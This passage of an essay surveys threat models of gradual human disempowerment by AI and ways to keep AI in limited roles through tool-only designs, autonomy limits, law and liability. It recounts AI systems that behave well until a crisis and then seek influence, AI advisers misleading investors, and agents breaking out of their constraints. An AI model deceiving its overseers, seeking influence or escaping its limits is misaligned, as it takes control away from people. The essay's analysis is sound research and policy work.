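In the second half of Christiano's essay, training produces some AI systems that seek influence. They behave well while that earns them more responsibility, then stop behaving well during a war, a cyberattack or another crisis in which people could not recover from many systems failing together. Such systems might also train their successors to share their goals, as Pistillo and colleagues fear. People could also lose control quietly, with military leaders giving an order and finding that nothing happens. Christiano presents both halves as what happens "if we fail to solve intent alignment", meaning if we fail to build AI that tries to do what its operators want.

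Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, attributes the loss of control to competition. In one of his stories, companies that don't adopt software to manage staff fall behind those that do. Automated companies in mining, construction, property and utilities increasingly trade with one another, until they need nothing from anyone else. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so courts find no harm to consumers. Governments cannot shut the companies down when people want them to, except through a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

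Critch also tells versions of the story in which engineers are automated before managers, or banks automate to keep up, and both end the same way. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there even if different people lead or someone briefly wanders off. Correcting one company or AI system would therefore achieve little if the competition continued.

It is unclear why the companies would carry on like this if each one's AI did what its owners wanted, because the owners also need food and clean water and could tell their companies to protect both. One possible explanation is that boards, afraid of falling behind, tell the AI to consult them less often. Each AI would then be following its instructions while the boards lost track of what their companies were doing.

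| Account | What goes wrong | Must AI systems be misaligned? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, on measurable goals | AI pursues a number that stands in for what people want | Yes, though none need be hostile |
| Christiano, on influence-seeking | AI behaves well until it no longer has to | Yes |
| Critch | Competition rewards companies for production above all | No single system need be the cause, but the companies' goals drift from people's |
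| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people | No |

If Christiano is right, building AI that does what its operators intend would prevent most of the damage. Critch thinks people would also have to reduce competitive pressure. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI system with its developers' intentions would not be enough, because every system could do its job properly while society still moved away from what people want.

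That probably understates how much aligned AI would help. If people had AI systems that told them the truth about where things were heading, they would be better able to notice the danger and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues do suggest AI delegates that could speak for people's interests, but they also admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

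### Why wouldn't people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse. In real societies, layoffs also lead to strikes, new parties and new laws, which slow the change that caused them. People may even react to an event before it happens, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people start because they expect very powerful AI, and thinks it could redirect or stop AI development.

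He is right that resistance plays a small part in Kulveit and colleagues' account, but they do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that the pressures on each institution spread to the others, and that limits on AI cost money, so companies have a reason to get round them. A country that limited AI by itself would fall behind countries that didn't. They also expect governments with AI-run surveillance and security forces to put down protests more easily.

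Jedlička's examples have mixed implications. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, lost. The government sent thousands of troops against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s had more success. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale. Farm labour was cheap, so farmers probably gave up little by doing without the machines.

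Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. The strike supports Jedlička's point that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites could. But the writers had power because studios could not get good scripts without them. If AI wrote scripts that audiences liked as much, the same strike would achieve far less. How well people can resist therefore depends largely on whether they act while employers still need their work.

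Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be worldwide, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's Communist Party controls AI closely. The EU example is fair, but China's is less reassuring, because a party that controls AI and public debate may keep its own power without giving citizens any. Jedlička accepts that disempowerment could proceed gradually for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a government that crushed the unrest could end up stronger.

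### Shares, laws and votes

A perhaps more natural reply, which Jedlička doesn't make, is that people have power that doesn't come from their labour. Pensioners do little paid work, but they own property, courts protect their rights, and politicians compete for their votes. If a society can treat retired people well, perhaps it could treat everyone well after AI took over their jobs.

Pensioners are a strong but incomplete example of people who are supported without working. Most worked and paid taxes for decades, and the workers who now support them have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows whether pensions would be as safe in a society where hardly anyone worked.

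Owners can lose influence when the economy changes around them. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Millidge (2025), who points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite starting out much richer. But the aristocrats owned land while factories became more important, whereas shareholders in AI companies would own what was growing. The aristocrats' decline was also slow, since the House of Lords kept its veto over most laws until 1911. Ownership seems likely to protect large shareholders for a long time, and to do much less for people with no shares.

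Christiano raises a different problem. Investors might own companies on paper while their AI advisers misled them about what their money achieved. That would require the advisers to be misaligned, so it doesn't support Kulveit and colleagues' claim that disempowerment could happen without misalignment.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to draft and interpret so much law that people can't follow it without AI. People already need lawyers, but a client can get a second opinion from a lawyer trained elsewhere. That second opinion would be less useful if every adviser used similar models. Laws also depend on officials to apply them, and human officials can refuse to carry out an unjust order.

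Elections could continue but have less influence on what governments do. If ministers relied on AI systems for options, forecasts and the wording of bills, they would keep their formal authority but have little effective authority, like the claims handler with 100 seconds per file. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government that didn't need its citizens would lose less by restricting their rights. This is premise 4, and some countries have already tested part of it.

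### Governments that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI with a "rentier state", which relies on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. They say such governments give less attention to their citizens because they can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. They don't test the comparison, but political scientists have studied rentier states for decades.

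In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic. But in 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that oil had held back democracy since the 1970s, when governments of developing countries took control of revenue that foreign companies had kept.

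That last result suggests much depends on who receives the money. If AI companies kept most of their profits, governments would still need to tax people or find money elsewhere, and the comparison would fit poorly. It would fit much better if governments taxed AI heavily to replace lost wages, which is also the most obvious way to help people who lose their jobs.

Individual countries show how much their history matters:

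| Country | Position when oil money arrived | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Established democracy that taxed its people | Remained a democracy and saved much of the money |
| Kuwait | Ruling family with a small population | Citizens pay no income tax and elected a parliament, which emirs suspended in 1976, 1986 and 2024 |
| Iran | Monarchy | Shah fell in 1979 after oil workers went on strike and the army stood aside |

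Norway is the best evidence against premise 4. Oil made its government richer, but the government didn't start ignoring voters, presumably because Norwegians already had strong institutions to hold it to account. Many of the countries adopting AI fastest are also established democracies. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their government still needs them.

Kuwait resembles relative disempowerment, since its citizens are well off but the emir can still suspend their parliament. Iranians overthrew the shah even though his government had plenty of oil money. He needed workers to pump the oil and soldiers to put down protests. A government with automated oilfields and security forces would need neither, so the oil states may understate the danger from AI. They support the claim that governments with income besides taxes can ignore people more easily, particularly where people had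 little power to begin with, but they don't show that the same would happen in established democracies.

### What would count as evidence

People can hand over a great deal and still be able to take it back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, therefore call disempowerment permanent only when people have no realistic way of restoring their influence, and say that delegation doesn't prove this by itself. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how complicated laws become. These would track delegation better than loss of control. Three other signs are closer to the question of whether people could take control back:

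| What to watch | Evidence for the argument | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals of delegation | Institutions keep AI systems that work well but that the public rejects | Institutions withdraw such systems even when this costs them money |
| Public spending | Budgets stop following voters' wishes as taxes on wages shrink | Budgets follow voters' wishes as closely as before |
| Return to human staff | Nobody can run essential services without the AI system, replace it or change its rules | Staff can run essential services without it, or managers can switch to another system |

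Many reversals so far came after the technology failed, as with McDonald's AI ordering, or a forecast proved wrong, as with Commonwealth Bank's job cuts. They show that firms can still reverse course, but not what happens when the AI works well. The resolution in Congress to repeal Medicare's AI trial is a better test. If the trial saved money and most voters still opposed it, ending it would be evidence that voters can stop a use of AI even when it saves money.

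Researchers could compare what people tell pollsters they want governments to spend with what governments actually spend each year. A gap by itself would prove little. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reported in 2014 that average Americans already had almost no independent influence on policy, once they accounted for the wishes of affluent people and interest groups, although other researchers dispute this. If the argument is right, the gap should widen most where governments come to rely less on taxing wages. If it widened equally everywhere, something else would probably be the cause.

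Going back to human staff can become impractical long before it is impossible. In the invented insurance case, the handler's load rose from 16 claims a day to 140, so the insurer would need almost nine times as many handlers to read every file properly again. It would also need people who knew how to judge a claim, which handlers hired since the change might never have learned. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a riskier version, a world in which very few people understand the most important fields.

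He also expects resistance from those who benefit. In an interview with AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast, he said that people would eventually be unable to undo the changes because almost everyone active in the world would oppose it, and he counted AI systems among those "people". A milder form of this opposition doesn't require AI systems to have wishes of their own. Customers used to getting an answer in two minutes and shareholders used to the savings would object to slower, more expensive human service.

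People can keep control of a system even when they can no longer go back to doing without it. No country could return to telephone operators connecting every call by hand, yet regulators can still set rules for phone companies, and customers can often switch providers. Similarly, control over an AI system that handles insurance claims would depend on whether the insurer's managers or a regulator could change how it handles them, check that the change had taken effect, and replace the system if it hadn't. The insurer could test part of this each year by having its claims handlers settle a sample of claims without the system and comparing their decisions with the system's.

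## Can AI be kept in limited roles?

An insurer that can change or replace its AI system keeps some control over it, and would keep more if the system could not do certain things. Developers can try to build such limits into a system, lawmakers can reserve decisions for people, and liability can make unsupervised AI too expensive. Any of these limits may fail if competitors who ignore it are faster or cheaper.

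### Systems that cannot act alone

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised an institute that hoped to build a powerful but safe AI agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage in which he asks why the AI should be an agent at all. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky called a system like this a tool. An agent can make the same calculation of which action would be best, but it then takes that action itself.

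Karnofsky's tool works with the data it has. If more data would help, it reports what it would collect and why, and a person decides whether to collect it. Karnofsky added that people could drop some of these reviews once the system had clearly worked as intended. Dropping any single review for this reason is sensible, but the firm in Hendrycks's story gradually stops checking its agent in the same way.

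In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described advanced AI as many services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a part, rather than as a single all-purpose agent. Some services would develop new ones, so together they could eventually do almost anything without any one system having broad goals.

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on the neural networks behind modern AI, wants a system that does not act at all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it a Scientist AI. One part proposes theories that could explain the available data, and another uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Each question has one correct probability, given the theories, so in the ideal case the system cannot choose an answer for its effect on the reader.

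Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, accept agents but want to limit their autonomy. They describe five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which function to run, and higher still, which steps to take and when to stop. At the top level, it writes and runs new code. Below that level, developers write every function the model can use, so they can leave out any that would, for example, contact strangers.

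| Design | What the system may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool | Rank options and display them | Carry one out |
| Drexler's services | Do bounded tasks, suggest strategies, control fast actions such as guiding a missile | Choose the strategy |
| Scientist AI | Estimate probabilities, and block other systems' risky actions | Pursue goals or keep a memory between questions |
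| Mitchell and colleagues' semi-autonomous agent | Plan and carry out many steps with functions that people wrote | Write and run its own code beyond set constraints |

Current products are already hard to keep within the last of these limits. Claude Code and Codex routinely write and run new code, which puts them at the top level. The paper's definition also includes the phrase "beyond predefined constraints", which might exempt an agent that can reach only one folder and has no internet access. That exemption depends on the constraints holding, and OpenAI's agents broke out of theirs in July 2026.

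A mathematical result suggests that nobody can fully check such agents in advance. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that no algorithm can predict, for every agent, whether it will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If the agent has limited memory and running time, the prediction is computable but still intractable. The paper also shows that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. People can still restrict what an agent's code can reach. For example, a program on a computer with no network connection cannot send an email, whatever its code contains.

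Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit, although their analysis lists efficiency and assistance among the benefits that can grow with autonomy. They may mean that semi-autonomous agents already provide most of these benefits, but programmers who pay for coding agents would probably disagree.

The Scientist AI has a different weakness. Bengio and colleagues admit that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and having another program carry out the answers. They propose using a second copy of the Scientist AI to withhold answers that seem too dangerous, and they say technical measures also need to be backed by laws and treaties.

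The same kind of check could supervise ordinary agents. If an agent proposed to install a software update, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the update if that chance was above a set limit. The limit would have to depend on how many actions the agent takes. If an agent took 10,000 independent actions, each with a risk just under one in 10,000, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%.

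Bengio's group has since made more room for AI systems to act. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a 2026 paper from his team, training never rewards the system for the consequences of its predictions. According to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the non-profit he founded, separate, auditable code handles any actions. The predictor could become part of an agent, according to the paper, but the paper's guarantees cover only the predictor.

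Those guarantees may not carry over to the whole system. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites Yin and colleagues' study of 750 tasks, in which an agent's safety depended more on how developers built it than on which model they chose. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends combining a Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that the predictor itself would run into the same alignment failures as agents.

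### Why tools turn into agents

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that limits like these won't last, for two reasons. The economic reason is that people want results more than advice. A driver wants to reach her destination without driving, and a trader wants profits rather than good tips that arrive too late. As software gets faster, waiting for a person to approve its actions also takes up a larger share of the total time (Amdahl's law), which adds to the pressure to let it act alone.

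The other reason is that agents learn better. They can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run next. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the dose, between 0 and 1,000 mg, at which a drug starts to work. It would need roughly 2,000 tests at random doses to narrow the answer to about 1 mg, but only ten if it always tested the middle of the remaining range. The essay adds that an agent can choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool.

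But choosing a dose doesn't require the power to administer it. Karnofsky's tool could recommend each dose to a researcher, and Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI to help design experiments. The researcher would have to act ten times, so the disadvantage of using a tool in this case is delay, which is the economic argument again.

The argument about learning is stronger when a system needs millions of attempts. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, first learned to predict human moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself. People could not have approved each move, and they didn't need to because moves in a simulated game harm no one. Bengio worries that training by reward may give a system goals that it keeps pursuing outside the game. The comparison of the best agent with the best tool covers only ability, and a slightly less capable system could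 still be the better choice if people can predict what it will do.

Much of what has happened since 2024 fits the essay's argument. Language models started out as predictors of text, which made them closer to Karnofsky's tool than to an agent. Developers then turned them into agents, and many Codex users have since handed over a full day's work in one request. Alphabet, which provides directions through Google Maps, now also sells driverless rides through Waymo.

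Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio accepts that most leading AI companies still favour agents because of pressure to make quick profits and cut costs. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reports that LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million. Klarna says a single chatbot has saved it more than $40 million.

But tools are still common. Most people drive themselves and use Google Maps to find their way. In about half of chat conversations, people still work through the task with Claude. Agents do much of their work in software engineering, where people can often undo a mistake. These uses support the essay's claim that there is pressure towards agents, but don't show that every tool will become one. Even according to the essay, regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the change.

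Drexler accepts that competition favours machines in fast tasks such as trading and missile defence, but not in choosing strategy. Strategic decisions leave people time to think, and an AI that could make an excellent decision could instead offer them several excellent options. He adds that a leader under time pressure could make a quick "gut choice" from those options.

That reply does more to protect formal authority than effective authority. In Anthropic's trial with analysts, the agent made most of the analysts' choices of method, although nobody was rushing them. Drexler wants AI advisers that are not trained to get their advice accepted, but he acknowledges that competition may favour systems whose messages are "perversely appealing".

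Karnofsky responded to the threat of a race by arguing that anyone reckless enough to release an unsafe agent to gain power would also ignore safety research. He therefore thought people would need security measures to stop such releases. Bengio also looks beyond how AI is designed and wants companies to stop developing ever more capable AI, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

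### Decisions that the law reserves for people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing them a loan. A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if another law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can explain their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

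Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, including many that employers, lenders and benefit offices use. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt from this rule.

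Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them, the National Law Review reported. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed loosening Article 22, so that a firm could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has replaced its version of Article 22 with rules that allow most automated decisions if people can contest them.

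American states have written narrower rules. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act lets health insurers use AI to analyse requests, but only a licensed clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually and use independent judgement. In September 2026 California banned firing decisions made by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill on AI in management the year before.

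All these laws depend on what counts as a human decision. A law that only required a doctor to make the decision might not have changed anything at Cigna, where a doctor already signed each rejection. Arizona's wording is better, but a regulator would have to prove that a doctor had not used independent judgement, and records of how long each review took would help with that.

European regulators have said in guidance on Article 22 that a firm can't avoid the article by adding a token human, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. The issue reached court in the Netherlands after Uber dismissed several drivers whom software had flagged for fraud. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted that Uber's staff had made the decisions. In 2023 the appeal court looked more closely at what the staff had done and found their role little more than symbolic.

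In December 2023, the EU's highest court closed another loophole in Article 22. The German credit agency SCHUFA said it only calculated scores and banks decided who received a loan. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to software that ranks job applicants for a recruiter who reads only the top 20. But both cases took years and depended on people willing to sue.

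Evasion is easier to miss when firms judge for themselves whether a law applies. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software that replaces human judgement or substantially assists it. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers there and found that 18 had published an audit. Some of the others probably used no such software, and some may have decided that their recruiters had more influence than the software. The researchers could not tell from outside which employers were breaking the law.

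California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, define human involvement more carefully. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, examine it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The claims handler with 100 seconds per file would probably fail this test, because she has the authority but no time to look at other information.

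### Making the firm pay

Lawmakers can also let firms choose how much checking to do, but make them pay for mistakes. The firm in the invoice example dropped a worthwhile review because its suppliers bore most of the losses. If the law made the firm and its rivals bear the whole loss from their own mistakes, they would keep their reviewers.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A person injured by a defective AI system won't have to prove that its maker was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not losses from being wrongly refused a job or loan. It therefore puts more pressure on makers of driverless cars than on makers of hiring software.

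Liability has little effect on a firm that can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets runs an agent that has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $50,000 a year, but the owners can lose only what the firm has, so their expected loss is $1,000 a year. If the law made the start-up insure against the full amount, an insurer would charge at least $50,000 a year or insist on better checks. California has a version of this rule for driverless cars, whose operators must show that they can pay $5 million in damages.

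Insurers can also refuse to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. A firm whose policy includes such a clause has a reason to keep AI in a supporting role, if its managers know about the exclusion.

A court also needs to find someone to hold responsible. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated tax-filing service whose owner nobody can trace. The service might pay no tax and so could undercut services with known owners. Fagan focuses on tax and regulation, but there would also be nobody to pay damages for the service's mistakes. He would let whoever first gains control of such a system own it, and offer bounties if the system isn't worth owning.

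Professional licensing puts some of the risk of careless work on the person who signs it. A doctor or lawyer can lose the right to practise, even if the work saved her employer money. Licensing can also keep AI out of a role altogether. In 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. In 2023 the start-up DoNotPay planned to have an AI system tell a defendant in traffic court what to argue. It dropped the plan after its founder said that state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution.

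States can waive licensing rules when they want the technology, as Utah did for Doctronic. The company reportedly bought malpractice insurance that covers its AI, so the threat of higher premiums partly replaced the threat of losing a licence. That may work well for harms that patients notice and report, but it would do less to prevent slightly wrong prescription renewals whose effects look like symptoms of the patient's illness.

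### When a rival ignores the limit

Limits on other profitable technologies have often had to survive a cheaper rival:

| Limit | Who could gain by ignoring it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| At least two pilots on an airliner | An airline that paid for only one | Has held |
| Phase-out of CFCs, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | A country that went on selling them | Largely held |
| Firemen on American diesel trains | Lorry companies, which the rule did not cover | Held for 26 years, then mostly failed |
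| Taxi licences | Ride-hailing companies | Failed in many cities |

An airline can't undercut its rivals by flying with one pilot, because the rule requiring two applies to them all and an inspector can count the people in the cockpit. Crew rules have changed as technology improved, though. Large airliners used to carry a flight engineer as well, but a US presidential task force approved two-person crews in 1981 and the job gradually disappeared. A 2025 study for Europe's aviation regulator could not show that leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise would be as safe as having two.

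The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, so that they would not gain an advantage over members. Countries also gave up less by joining because companies could develop substitutes. Bengio and colleagues hope for something similar with AI, arguing that governments would find it easier to agree on limits for dangerous agents if safer systems provided many of the same benefits.

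Railway firemen shovelled coal on steam engines, and diesel engines don't burn coal. A 1937 agreement still kept firemen on most diesel trains. The agreement covered rival railways but not lorries, which were taking freight from all of them. In 1963 arbitrators let the railways remove about 90% of firemen from freight and yard work. Safety arguments for a second person in the cab were hard to win when that person's original job no longer existed. Laws that reserve decisions for people could fail in the same way if those people only sign off on what an AI system has decided.

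Taxi licences limited who could carry passengers for money, but Uber and its competitors offered rides without buying licences, arguing that they were technology companies. The rule failed partly because many of the passengers it was meant to protect preferred the new service. City governments mostly changed their rules to permit it, and the price of a New York taxi licence fell from more than $1 million in 2014 to less than a fifth of that a few years later.

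Of the three, design limits are the least likely to survive a cheaper rival on their own. A company that sells only tools can't stop a customer from connecting them to a program that acts, or from buying an agent elsewhere. Automated checks on agents are more likely to last, because they can be faster than the person they replace. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, lets developers work with fewer interruptions and still blocks many dangerous actions. But it only limits what an agent may do and doesn't return it to an advisory role, so it does little for someone who wants people to make the decisions.

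Legal limits can survive if they cover every competitor in the market and an inspector can see when someone breaks them. The GDPR meets the first condition fairly well, since it covers foreign firms that offer services to people in the EU. Requirements for human review often fail the second, because a regulator can check that someone signed off on a decision but not whether they thought about it. Governments compete as well, and the EU's postponement shows that lawmakers can weaken a limit before it has applied to anyone. Limits on weapons are even harder to maintain, because no authority can enforce them on all the rivals.

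Of the three, only liability can raise a careless firm's costs, and only if victims notice the harm and the firm can pay. This works reasonably well for car crashes but is harder in health insurance, because few patients appeal. If an ordinary insurer wrongly refused 100 treatments worth $1,000 each, and patients overturned ten of the refusals, it would still be $90,000 better off. To remove that gain, a regulator would have to fine it about $9,000 for each overturned refusal, on top of the cost of the treatment. Hurrying its doctors would then give an insurer no cost advantage for rivals to copy, though the fines would also give all insurers a reason to approve some treatments that patients don't need.
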